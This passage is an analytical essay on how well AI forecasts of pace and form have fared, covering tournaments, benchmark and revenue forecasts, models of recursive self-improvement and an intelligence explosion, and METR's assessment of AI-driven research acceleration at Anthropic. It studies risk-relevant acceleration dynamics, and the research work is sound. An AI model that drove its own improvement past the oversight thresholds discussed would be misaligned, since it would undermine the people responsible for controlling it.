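It is too early to score Cotra's forecast or Erdil's, but the deadlines for well over a hundred shorter-term forecasts about AI have passed. Some were about pace, such as the best score on a named test at the end of a year, and others were about form, such as which abilities AI would gain first or which company would do what. Taken together, they don't show that people forecast pace better than form.

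### Scores on named tests

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics, and *superforecasters*, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that had answers by 2025. On four measures of AI ability, participants had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

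| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Four events that each have a 10% chance rarely all happen. These four surprises were related, though, because better reasoning in language models would have helped with all of them.

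The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. The median superforecaster also expected machines to capture 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did, and the median expert expected 60 times as much.

Across all 38 questions, individual participants failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. The institute notes that the rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

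A later survey had better results. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast the end of 2025, and 421 took part. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened:

| Test | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
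| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky, because two opposite errors nearly canceled. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it.

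Some of the scores aren't quite comparable either. The 24% came from OpenAI's own testing, while the final result came from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's tests of o3 gave at most 18.7%. OSWorld's makers also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, the kind of revision Costa warned about.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On the five tests, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained the result, so people were about as uncertain as they should have been, which is unusual. When the researcher Nicholas Carlini asked his readers for 90% ranges on an AI programming question, their ranges were so narrow that at most half could contain the answer, whatever it turned out to be.

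The AI Digest respondents were not typical forecasters. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The writer Benjamin Todd joined a different panel in August 2025 and predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of that panel, yet his figure was lower than the AI Digest respondents' prediction for the end of 2025. The actual score was 94% by September 2026, Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

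Todd's panel belongs to the Forecasting Research Institute. *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* says it includes more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, also from the institute, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier leading models had solved one each. On a test this small, solving a few more problems can make a forecast look wrong by years.

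In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year, at an 80% chance of success. The record was then 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The experts' figure implies a doubling about every seven months, the same as METR's long-term rate for 50% time horizons. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The panel had forecast a reasonable continuation of the long-term trend, but a single model achieved most of the increase the experts expected with more than seven months left in the year.

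### Revenue and public concern

The AI Digest respondents were much less accurate about revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue (a year's revenue at the current rate) of $16 billion at the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, and only 58% of their 80% confidence ranges included it.

Part of the error came from a low starting figure. The survey form listed $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but by December the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure on the form, and the same multiple of $6.4 billion is about $22 billion, which is still much too low. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold in the year, while many respondents who explained their reasoning had assumed two- or threefold growth.

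But they overestimated how much public concern would grow. About 0.45% of Americans had named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The median respondent expected that share to reach 2% by the end of 2025, but it reached about 0.6%.

Cotra, who came third in the survey, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. She noted that this was the reverse of the usual view that people underestimate AI's scores and overestimate its usefulness.

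The respondents were good at forecasting some rates and bad at others. They forecast benchmark scores well but revenue badly. Revenue at a given date is also a measure of pace, and its unit is clearer than a benchmark's.

### Events and the order of abilities

The annual State of AI Report makes about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades them itself a year later. Of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits. One can't tell whether 48% is good, because the report attaches no probabilities to its predictions and anyone could get a higher rate by predicting that nothing unusual would happen.

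The team finds that its misses have mostly been about timing more than direction. In 2018, it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. In 2023, it predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion training a single model, which also came true too late to count.

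This suggests that form can be easier to forecast than pace, but the comparison favors form, because a prediction about timing fails on a fixed date, while a prediction about direction can still come true later. The team also lists cases where it picked the right trend but the wrong company, such as its prediction about Apple running AI on its own devices. Predictions of form that have to name the company are more detailed and fail more often.

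Cotra's predictions for 2026 are a better test of whether anyone can forecast the order in which abilities arrive. In January she chose an easier and a harder task in each of five fields. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for each harder one. In August she scored them on Planned Obsolescence (2026):

| Field | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
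|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2*: not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party: unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests: far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video: close | Make a longer film that could pass for a festival entry: not done |
| Game design | Make a simple visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent text game: not done |
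| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad: done | Write a paper good enough for a top journal: arguably done |

Cotra's probabilities imply that AI should complete about five of the ten tasks by the end of December. By mid-August it had completed four, counting generously. She judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had expected, which is a fairly small error in pace. Her forecast of the order was worse, since AI had arguably produced publishable mathematics, which she thought unlikely, before anyone could show that it had organized a birthday party. The mathematics result is ambiguous because AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with formally checked proofs, but people doubted that the agents could write up the work unaided. Cotra warns that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks tend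 to be easier for AI.

AI researchers misjudged progress in mathematics by much more. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 of them gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He was wrong about pace, because FrontierMath scores rose faster than he expected. He was also wrong about form, because he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

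Forecasts of many dates can be right on average but wrong about the order of events. In 2016, 352 AI experts predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at their predictions and found that the experts' overall view of progress had been "just right." By then AI could write a high-school essay but still couldn't fold laundry or master Angry Birds.

### A scenario with both kinds of prediction

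*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicts both the pace and the form of AI development through 2027. It gives figures for test scores, computing and revenue, and describes what AI systems would be like. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, concluded that the measured quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted speed, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

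For instance, they predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%. They predicted $18 billion in revenue for OpenAI, slightly below the actual figure of about $20 billion. Among their qualitative predictions, they correctly expected programming agents to start changing the profession while AI personal assistants struggled to find users. They wrongly expected one company to lead its rivals by three to nine months, when the actual gap was roughly zero to two months.

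The scenario did better on form, but mostly on statements that are hard to get clearly wrong. A prediction that agents will be impressive but unreliable fits far more outcomes than a prediction that they will score 85%. Its creators admit that some of the descriptions were already true in April 2025, and they gave no overall score for the rest.

The 65% isn't very firm either. It is an average across categories of prediction, and averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, partly because seven of them concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. In July, after more results, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo raised the overall figure to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70 to 90%.

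### Asking what and when about the same discovery

A fairer comparison would put questions about form and timing to the same forecaster about the same event. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, did this with AI models as the forecasters. They collected 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026 and turned them into 17,429 questions, a set they call CUSP. For each model, they looked mainly at advances from after its *cutoff*, the date when its training data end. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did as follows:

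| Question | GPT-5.4 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Which of four approaches will produce the advance? | 79% right | 25% by guessing |
| Will the advance happen by a given date? | 49% right | 57% by always answering no |
| In which month will it become public? | On average 9.5 months too late | |

GPT-5.4 only had to pick the right approach from four options, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks that form is easier to forecast than timing. When the model had to propose its own approach, its answers scored only 3.3 out of 10 for matching what the scientists did, though they scored much higher for feasibility.

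The study's design partly explains the lateness. Only advances published by March 2026 could enter the set, and GPT-5.4's cutoff was August 2025. A date it picked after its cutoff could be at most about seven months too early, but it could be years too late. In one case it predicted November 2029 for a finding about opioid drugs that appeared in December 2025. Wu and colleagues report that always naming the average publication date would have beaten every model, but nobody could have known that average in advance.

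The yes-or-no questions may not measure foresight very well. GPT-5.4 did hardly any better on advances from before its cutoff, which its training data could have covered, than on later ones, so the difficulty of prediction can't be the only reason it failed.

People did better than an older model, GPT-4o, when both had the same background information about 100 advances in AI. They were right 73% of the time about whether an advance would happen and 67% of the time about which approach would produce it. Since guessing gives 50% on the first question and 25% on the second, they seem to have been at least as good at predicting the approach as at predicting whether the advance would happen. Their score on dates was equivalent to being off by about four months every time. However, many of the advances had already happened when they took part. The researchers told them to skip any they recognized,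 but some may have half remembered the answer.

Newer AI systems might also do better. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but chance could easily explain the margin. Alexander says nobody yet knows how well AI's success carries over to less traditional questions.

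### Were the questions equally hard?

The tournaments and scorecards don't allow a simple ranking of pace and form forecasts, because their questions differ in difficulty. A forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified can be nearly right when the answer is 81%, while one that names the wrong company gets half credit at best. The forecast horizons also range from less than a year for some panel questions to three decades for the researchers' mathematics date.

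Forecasters of pace also get help with form, because whoever writes the question has already chosen what to measure. A person who predicts next year's FrontierMath score doesn't have to predict that mathematics will matter or that somebody will build a test of it. Lifland and Kokotajlo say they registered no predictions for several of the tests they now consider most important because those tests didn't exist when they wrote *AI 2027*. Existing questions can also become impossible to score. The AI Digest organizers asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of how dangerous its models were in each of four areas. OpenAI raised three of the ratings but removed the fourth area, persuasion, from its system, so nobody could score the forecasts.

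### Why were so many forecasts too low?

Todd attributes his errors partly to the change of trend in 2024. In early 2025, he didn't know whether the faster progress would continue, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a sensible response to uncertainty and would have been about right if progress had slowed a little. The panel's forecast for METR's time horizon also fits this explanation.

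But forecasts were already too low before 2024. The researcher Jacob Steinhardt organized forecasting contests on AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts that forecasters expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57.1%, but it reached 67.5%. Results fell in the "far right tail" of what participants thought possible, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Machine-learning researchers did better in the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

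Todd's other explanation applies to both periods. He had thought of scores in percentage points, so after a rise from 2% to 4%, a later rise from 10% to 12% seemed natural. On the logistic scale that Ho and colleagues use, the later rise would end closer to 20%. Thinking in percentage points would therefore make forecasts too low whenever models were just starting to succeed at a test. It doesn't explain the revenue forecasts, because people did think in multiples there but chose one that was too small.

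Superforecasters may also be too inclined to expect little change, because most built their reputations on geopolitical questions, where that is often the right answer. This could explain why they gave lower probabilities to AI progress than experts did, but not why they expected so much from carbon capture.

Another possibility is that people underestimate whatever developers are trying to improve. In a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, participants underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no overall bias across the tournament's 69 resolved questions, and no sign that forecasts about two years ahead were worse than those less than a year ahead. The revenue forecasts fit the pattern, since developers were also trying to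 increase revenue. But some AI Digest respondents had allowed for developers' efforts on SWE-bench Verified, and the median forecast for that benchmark was too high.

Some forecasts overestimated the pace. *AI 2027* was too fast on most of its measures, as Kurzweil had been about the computers of 2019. Todd found that AI company leaders had also been slightly too optimistic, and that a good rule would have been to expect whatever they promised within six months to take six to 18 months. These people expected rapid progress before it happened, and most of the forecasts in the record come from years when progress was rapid. If progress had stalled in 2025, the superforecasters would probably have been more accurate than them without being any more skilled than they are now.

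## Does the pace stay predictable when AI does the research?

Most past AI progress came from research that people did themselves. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company now hands a growing share of AI development to its own models. If this went far enough, an AI system could design and build its successor without help. Anthropic calls this recursive self-improvement and considers it possible but not inevitable. I. J. Good expected the pace to become explosive at that point.

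Better AI speeds up AI research, which in turn makes AI better. Two things weaken this feedback. Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. They also need computing power to test their ideas, and better AI doesn't by itself increase the supply of chips. The long-run pace depends on whether the feedback is stronger than these obstacles, and a small error in estimating this can make a forecast badly wrong.

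### Three curves that start out alike

A very simple model shows why. Let A be the level of AI technology, starting at 1, and t the time:

dA/dt = A^(1+ε)

The left-hand side is the speed at which A is growing. Dividing both sides by A gives a proportional growth rate of A^ε, so everything depends on ε, the balance between the feedback and the obstacles. If ε is zero, they cancel out and A grows at a constant percentage rate. If ε is positive, growth speeds up as A rises, and if it is negative, growth slows down. The solution is:

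A = (1 − εt)^(−1/ε), or e^t if ε is zero

| Time | ε = −0.1 | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 14 | 20 | 35 |
| 5 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 22,000 | infinite |

If A were the efficiency of AI methods and was initially tripling every year, one unit of time would be about 11 months, and the last column would reach infinity after about nine years.

At time 1, the highest value is only 11% above the lowest, so a modest error in measuring A would hide the difference. A real forecaster would also have to estimate the starting growth rate from the same data, which makes the problem much harder. If the starting rates differ slightly, all three curves can pass through the same points at times 0 and 1 and stay within about 2.5% of each other in between. Yet by time 5 they reach about 68, 148 and 640.

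Waiting for more data makes the accelerating and slowing cases easier to distinguish, but leaves less time to act on the forecast. By time 3 in the original table, the growth rate has risen by 43% in the accelerating case and fallen by 23% in the slowing one. A forecaster could probably detect either change, but by then A has already grown 35-fold in the accelerating case.

Even a clear acceleration might have nothing to do with feedback. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increases, the combined growth rate rises toward Anthropic's, even if neither company speeds up.

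### What the simple model leaves out

The model combines computing power, the number of researchers, money and training time into one constant, ε. It also leaves out decisions to slow down. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that, during METR's study of Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down.

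No real quantity can become infinite, either. Mathematicians call growth like that in the last column *hyperbolic*. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, points out that in finite natural systems, frictions usually slow such growth long before it reaches infinity, producing an S-shaped curve. For AI research, nobody knows when this slowing will begin.

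Genewein and colleagues estimate the current pace by multiplying three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for computing per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for the efficiency of methods. The product is about 11, which they round down to 10. They add that efficiency gains have come largely from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs, which is one of the conditions for a predictable pace.

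Genewein and colleagues don't claim to know how a tenfold yearly increase in effective compute will affect AI's abilities, which could grow linearly, exponentially or anywhere in between. The factor of 10 is also uncertain, and the uncertainty compounds. If a forecaster knows only that the factor is between 5 and 20, the highest estimate of total growth is 64 times the lowest after three years and about a million times the lowest after ten. Genewein and colleagues warn that under such growth a median forecast may not be much use to anyone making decisions.

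### Two conditions for an explosion

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) tries to replace ε with measurable quantities. He asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. He calls such self-sustaining acceleration a *software-driven intelligence explosion*.

In his model, research consists of many tasks. Better AI raises both *capability*, the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency*, how much research it gets done on the tasks it can do with a given amount of computing.

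Efficiency isn't enough by itself. Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks instantly but none of the others. People can then concentrate on the other half, with twice as many working on each task. If every task is indispensable, research goes at most twice as fast, however fast the AI is. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is ten times. The general formula is:

maximum speed-up = 1 / (share of tasks left to people)^(1/(1 − σ))

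Here σ measures how far doing more of one task can make up for doing less of another, with zero meaning not at all. Tadepalli uses 0.61, which raises the two limits to about 6 and 370.

Greater capability isn't enough by itself either. If AI learns to do more kinds of task but becomes no more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work. The number of "AI researchers" stays the same, while new ideas keep getting harder to find.

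Efficiency and capability therefore both have to improve fast enough, and the slower one sets the long-run pace. Tadepalli calculates a *return* for each. The efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. The capability return is the same measure for the maximum speed-up in the formula above. If both returns are above one, each doubling of research produces more than enough improvement to drive the next doubling, and ε in the simple model is positive. If either is below one, ε is negative.

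He estimates that efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and the research staff of leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale:

efficiency return = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Capability is harder to measure. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 task types and rated how far AI has taken over each, but according to Tadepalli it has published only the totals, so he uses METR's time horizons instead. He assumes that a model can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, and he estimates that each doubling of that length lets AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people. He gets a capability return of 3.45 when he counts only the growth in time horizons that came from better methods.

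The 60% figure comes from the lengths of 96 tasks that METR chose for its tests, and an AI company's research may not have the same mix of task lengths. Tadepalli gives a range of about 30% to 73%. But the capability return is so far above one that only a large error would change the conclusion, whereas an error of 7% in the efficiency return would be enough.

To see how much the uncertainty matters, he drew values for six inputs at random from plausible ranges, 200,000 times:

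| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above one (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only the capability return above one | 37% |
| Only the efficiency return above one | 7% |
| Neither above one | 7% |

Tadepalli stresses that the 49% depends on the ranges he chose, so it is not the probability of an explosion. He puts more weight on what would narrow the uncertainty. Learning the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of it, compared with 24% for learning the other five inputs together. An explosion occurred in 85% of the draws with the fastest fifth of efficiency rates and in none of those with the slowest fifth.

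This partly helps a forecaster of pace, because the most important unknown is a rate that may be measurable without knowing which methods researchers will find next. But estimates of that rate differ widely. One, based on the falling price of running models with downloadable weights, is about 3.2-fold a year. Another, which counts only improvements that help equally at every scale of computing, is about 9% a year. Other researchers' estimates of the return itself also fall on both sides of one, with central values from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

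The model also has important gaps, which Tadepalli lists. It includes the computing power needed to run AI researchers but not what they need for experiments, which may be one of the largest bottlenecks. It doesn't cover research that AI does entirely by itself. If an AI became better than any person at choosing what to investigate, the model could represent this only as a gain in efficiency on that one task.

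### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In November METR published an unusually close study of Anthropic. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup was 1.3 times or 3 times.

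The main evidence METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other companies might tune their models more closely to the tests.

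Anthropic's published scores after Mythos Preview looked more like a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could support that reading, but argues that the unreleased models METR saw rule it out. If he is right, an outsider who followed every release would still have missed the change of pace.

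METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. But it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though there were "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon. So people still seemed to be making the decisions that matter most for the direction of research.

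Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. The removed evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which is close to what Tadepalli most wanted to know. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

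The redactions also affected a dispute over a threshold. Anthropic's safety policy calls for a response if AI makes progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. In August Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research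 right now*. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, thought it already had.

The estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, a range too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. A company can measure its own pace with far more data than outsiders have and still not know whether that pace has doubled.

### The case for rapid acceleration

Cotra argues that a doubling of the overall pace means AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two.

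Cotra's argument has three steps. First, capabilities depend on both training compute and methods, so if training compute is growing at the same rate as before, better methods must account for the whole speed-up. If methods used to supply two-thirds of progress, they now have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the overall pace, and if they supplied half, three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

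Second, finding better methods takes both labor and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

rate of improvement in methods ∝ √labor × √computing for experiments

With the same amount of computing, methods that improve three times as fast require nine times the labor. Her range of two to three therefore corresponds to four to nine times the labor.

Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so further progress takes more and more labor. Allowing for this, Cotra arrives at a speed-up of about 10 times today. She compares it to every Anthropic researcher living through ten days for each day in the outside world. Anthropic's staff had informally estimated about 12.

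If AI is already helping this much, the next models should help more. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The simple model illustrates how the date could be so close. Whenever ε is positive, the growth rate doubles exactly halfway to the date at which the model reaches infinity, so if feedback had taken a year to double the pace, only one more year would remain. But METR compared average rates in two periods, and a single step up in pace would fit that comparison as well as compounding acceleration does.

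*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data on its use of AI in research that Claude will be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly doing nearly all of it by the end of that year.

The staff's figure of 12 is weak support. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report and criticized Anthropic's use of a staff survey, partly because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. But METR also criticized the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of the research itself.

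METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) provides more direct evidence from a small experiment. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours to speed up the same model-training program. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with a single task, and it compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI.

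### The case for bottlenecks

A few weeks after METR's report, Tadepalli questioned how much of the acceleration AI had caused. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to give them more computing for experiments too. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a formula much like Cotra's, which he takes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

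rate of improvement in methods ∝ labor^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45

If methods improve three times as fast while computing for experiments stays the same, labor must have risen by a factor of 3^(1/0.55), or about 7.4. If computing rose in proportion to labor, each needs to have risen only threefold. On this basis, Tadepalli lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's figure of 80% to less than half.

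His objection is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because the compute researchers use for experiments is separate from the compute used to train the final model. The objection matters for the future because chips for experiments cost money and take time to build, so an acceleration that depends on them can't simply sustain itself.

Davidson, who built one of the earlier models of this feedback, divides it into three stages. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) asks what the study changes about each:

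1. **Better AI supplies more research labor.** Davidson now thinks this effect is much stronger than he had believed.
2. **More labor produces more research overall.** He thinks this effect is somewhat stronger than he had believed, but a shortage of computing for experiments could still limit it.
3. **More research produces better AI.** He thinks this effect is only a little stronger than he had believed.

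Some economists had argued that extra labor would hardly help without extra computing. Davidson thinks a doubling of the pace rules out the strongest form of that view, but not a computing shortage that starts to matter later. He reasons that labor growth had accelerated while computing growth had not, a premise Tadepalli disputes. If Anthropic gave its researchers much more computing as AI sped them up, the doubling is weaker evidence of what will happen when it can't provide more. Figures for how Anthropic has divided its chips between experiments and other work would help settle the disagreement.

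Davidson also distinguishes a faster pace from an accelerating one. He expects that handing all AI research to AI would make progress two to three times as fast, even if the feedback was too weak to keep accelerating it. A doubling of the pace could therefore be either the start of an explosion or much of a one-time gain.

Figures from OpenAI suggest that AI's research ability is very uneven. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users.

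How much that remaining work matters depends on where progress comes from, and so does a forecast of the pace. In METR's pilot, Fable 5 helped people with a task that had a clear score. If AI progress comes largely from many small improvements, as Genewein and colleagues believe, models like Fable 5 could speed it up a lot without inventing anything important. If it depends on occasional major new methods, they might help much less.

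### What forecasters expected

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely a threefold acceleration was, meaning that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. These medians are only a rough guide, because there were few participants and some of them gave answers that differed by several orders of magnitude on some questions.

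The participants also said how they would change their forecasts if AI gained certain abilities. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians would be 20.5% and 18%, so the superforecasters would nearly agree with the experts. If AI beat people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, the forecasts would change little, because many participants already expected that by 2027. The expert participants thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

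The acceleration may already be close to threefold. Ho and colleagues found that the pace roughly doubled in April 2024, after the end of the comparison period, and METR estimates a further acceleration by a factor of 1.4 for all developers and 1.9 for Anthropic. Multiplying the earlier doubling by these factors gives a current pace of 2.7 to 3.7 times the old one. This calculation combines different indexes and assumes that the pace just before April 2024 was typical of the whole period since 2018. The pace would also have to last for two years to count.

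Close observers also underestimated the recent acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial one, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

The pilot study also asked about extreme events, such as the world's energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. The median expert gave each event a chance of more than 18%, and the median superforecaster less than 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when asked to suppose that AI progress had become three or even ten times as fast, but the gap between them did not close. Even when participants assumed the same pace, they had different ideas of what AI would have become. Most experts took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI would match people in general, while the superforecasters disagreed among themselves about whether it would.

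## How can a forecaster keep the two kinds of prediction apart?

The participants in that pilot study each gave a single probability for a threefold acceleration, though they disagreed about what AI would become if it happened. A forecaster can state the two beliefs separately, in six steps:

1. Name the quantity, its scale and its source, such as METR's 50% time horizon, counted in doublings, on a particular version of METR's tasks.
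2. Forecast how much the quantity will change if the form of AI stays the same, as a distribution instead of a single number.
3. List the changes of form that could alter the pace, and add a remainder for changes nobody has thought of.
4. Give each possibility a probability, so that they add up to 100%, and its own distribution for the pace.
5. Combine the distributions, weighting each by its probability.
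6. When the date arrives, score the forecast of form and the forecast of pace separately.

### An invented example

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that time horizons will keep doubling every seven months. The other 30% goes to a new method that halves the doubling time to three and a half months, starting now. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity the remainder is zero. Over 24 months:

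mean = 0.7 × 24/7 + 0.3 × 24/3.5 = 0.7 × 3.43 + 0.3 × 6.86 ≈ 4.5 doublings

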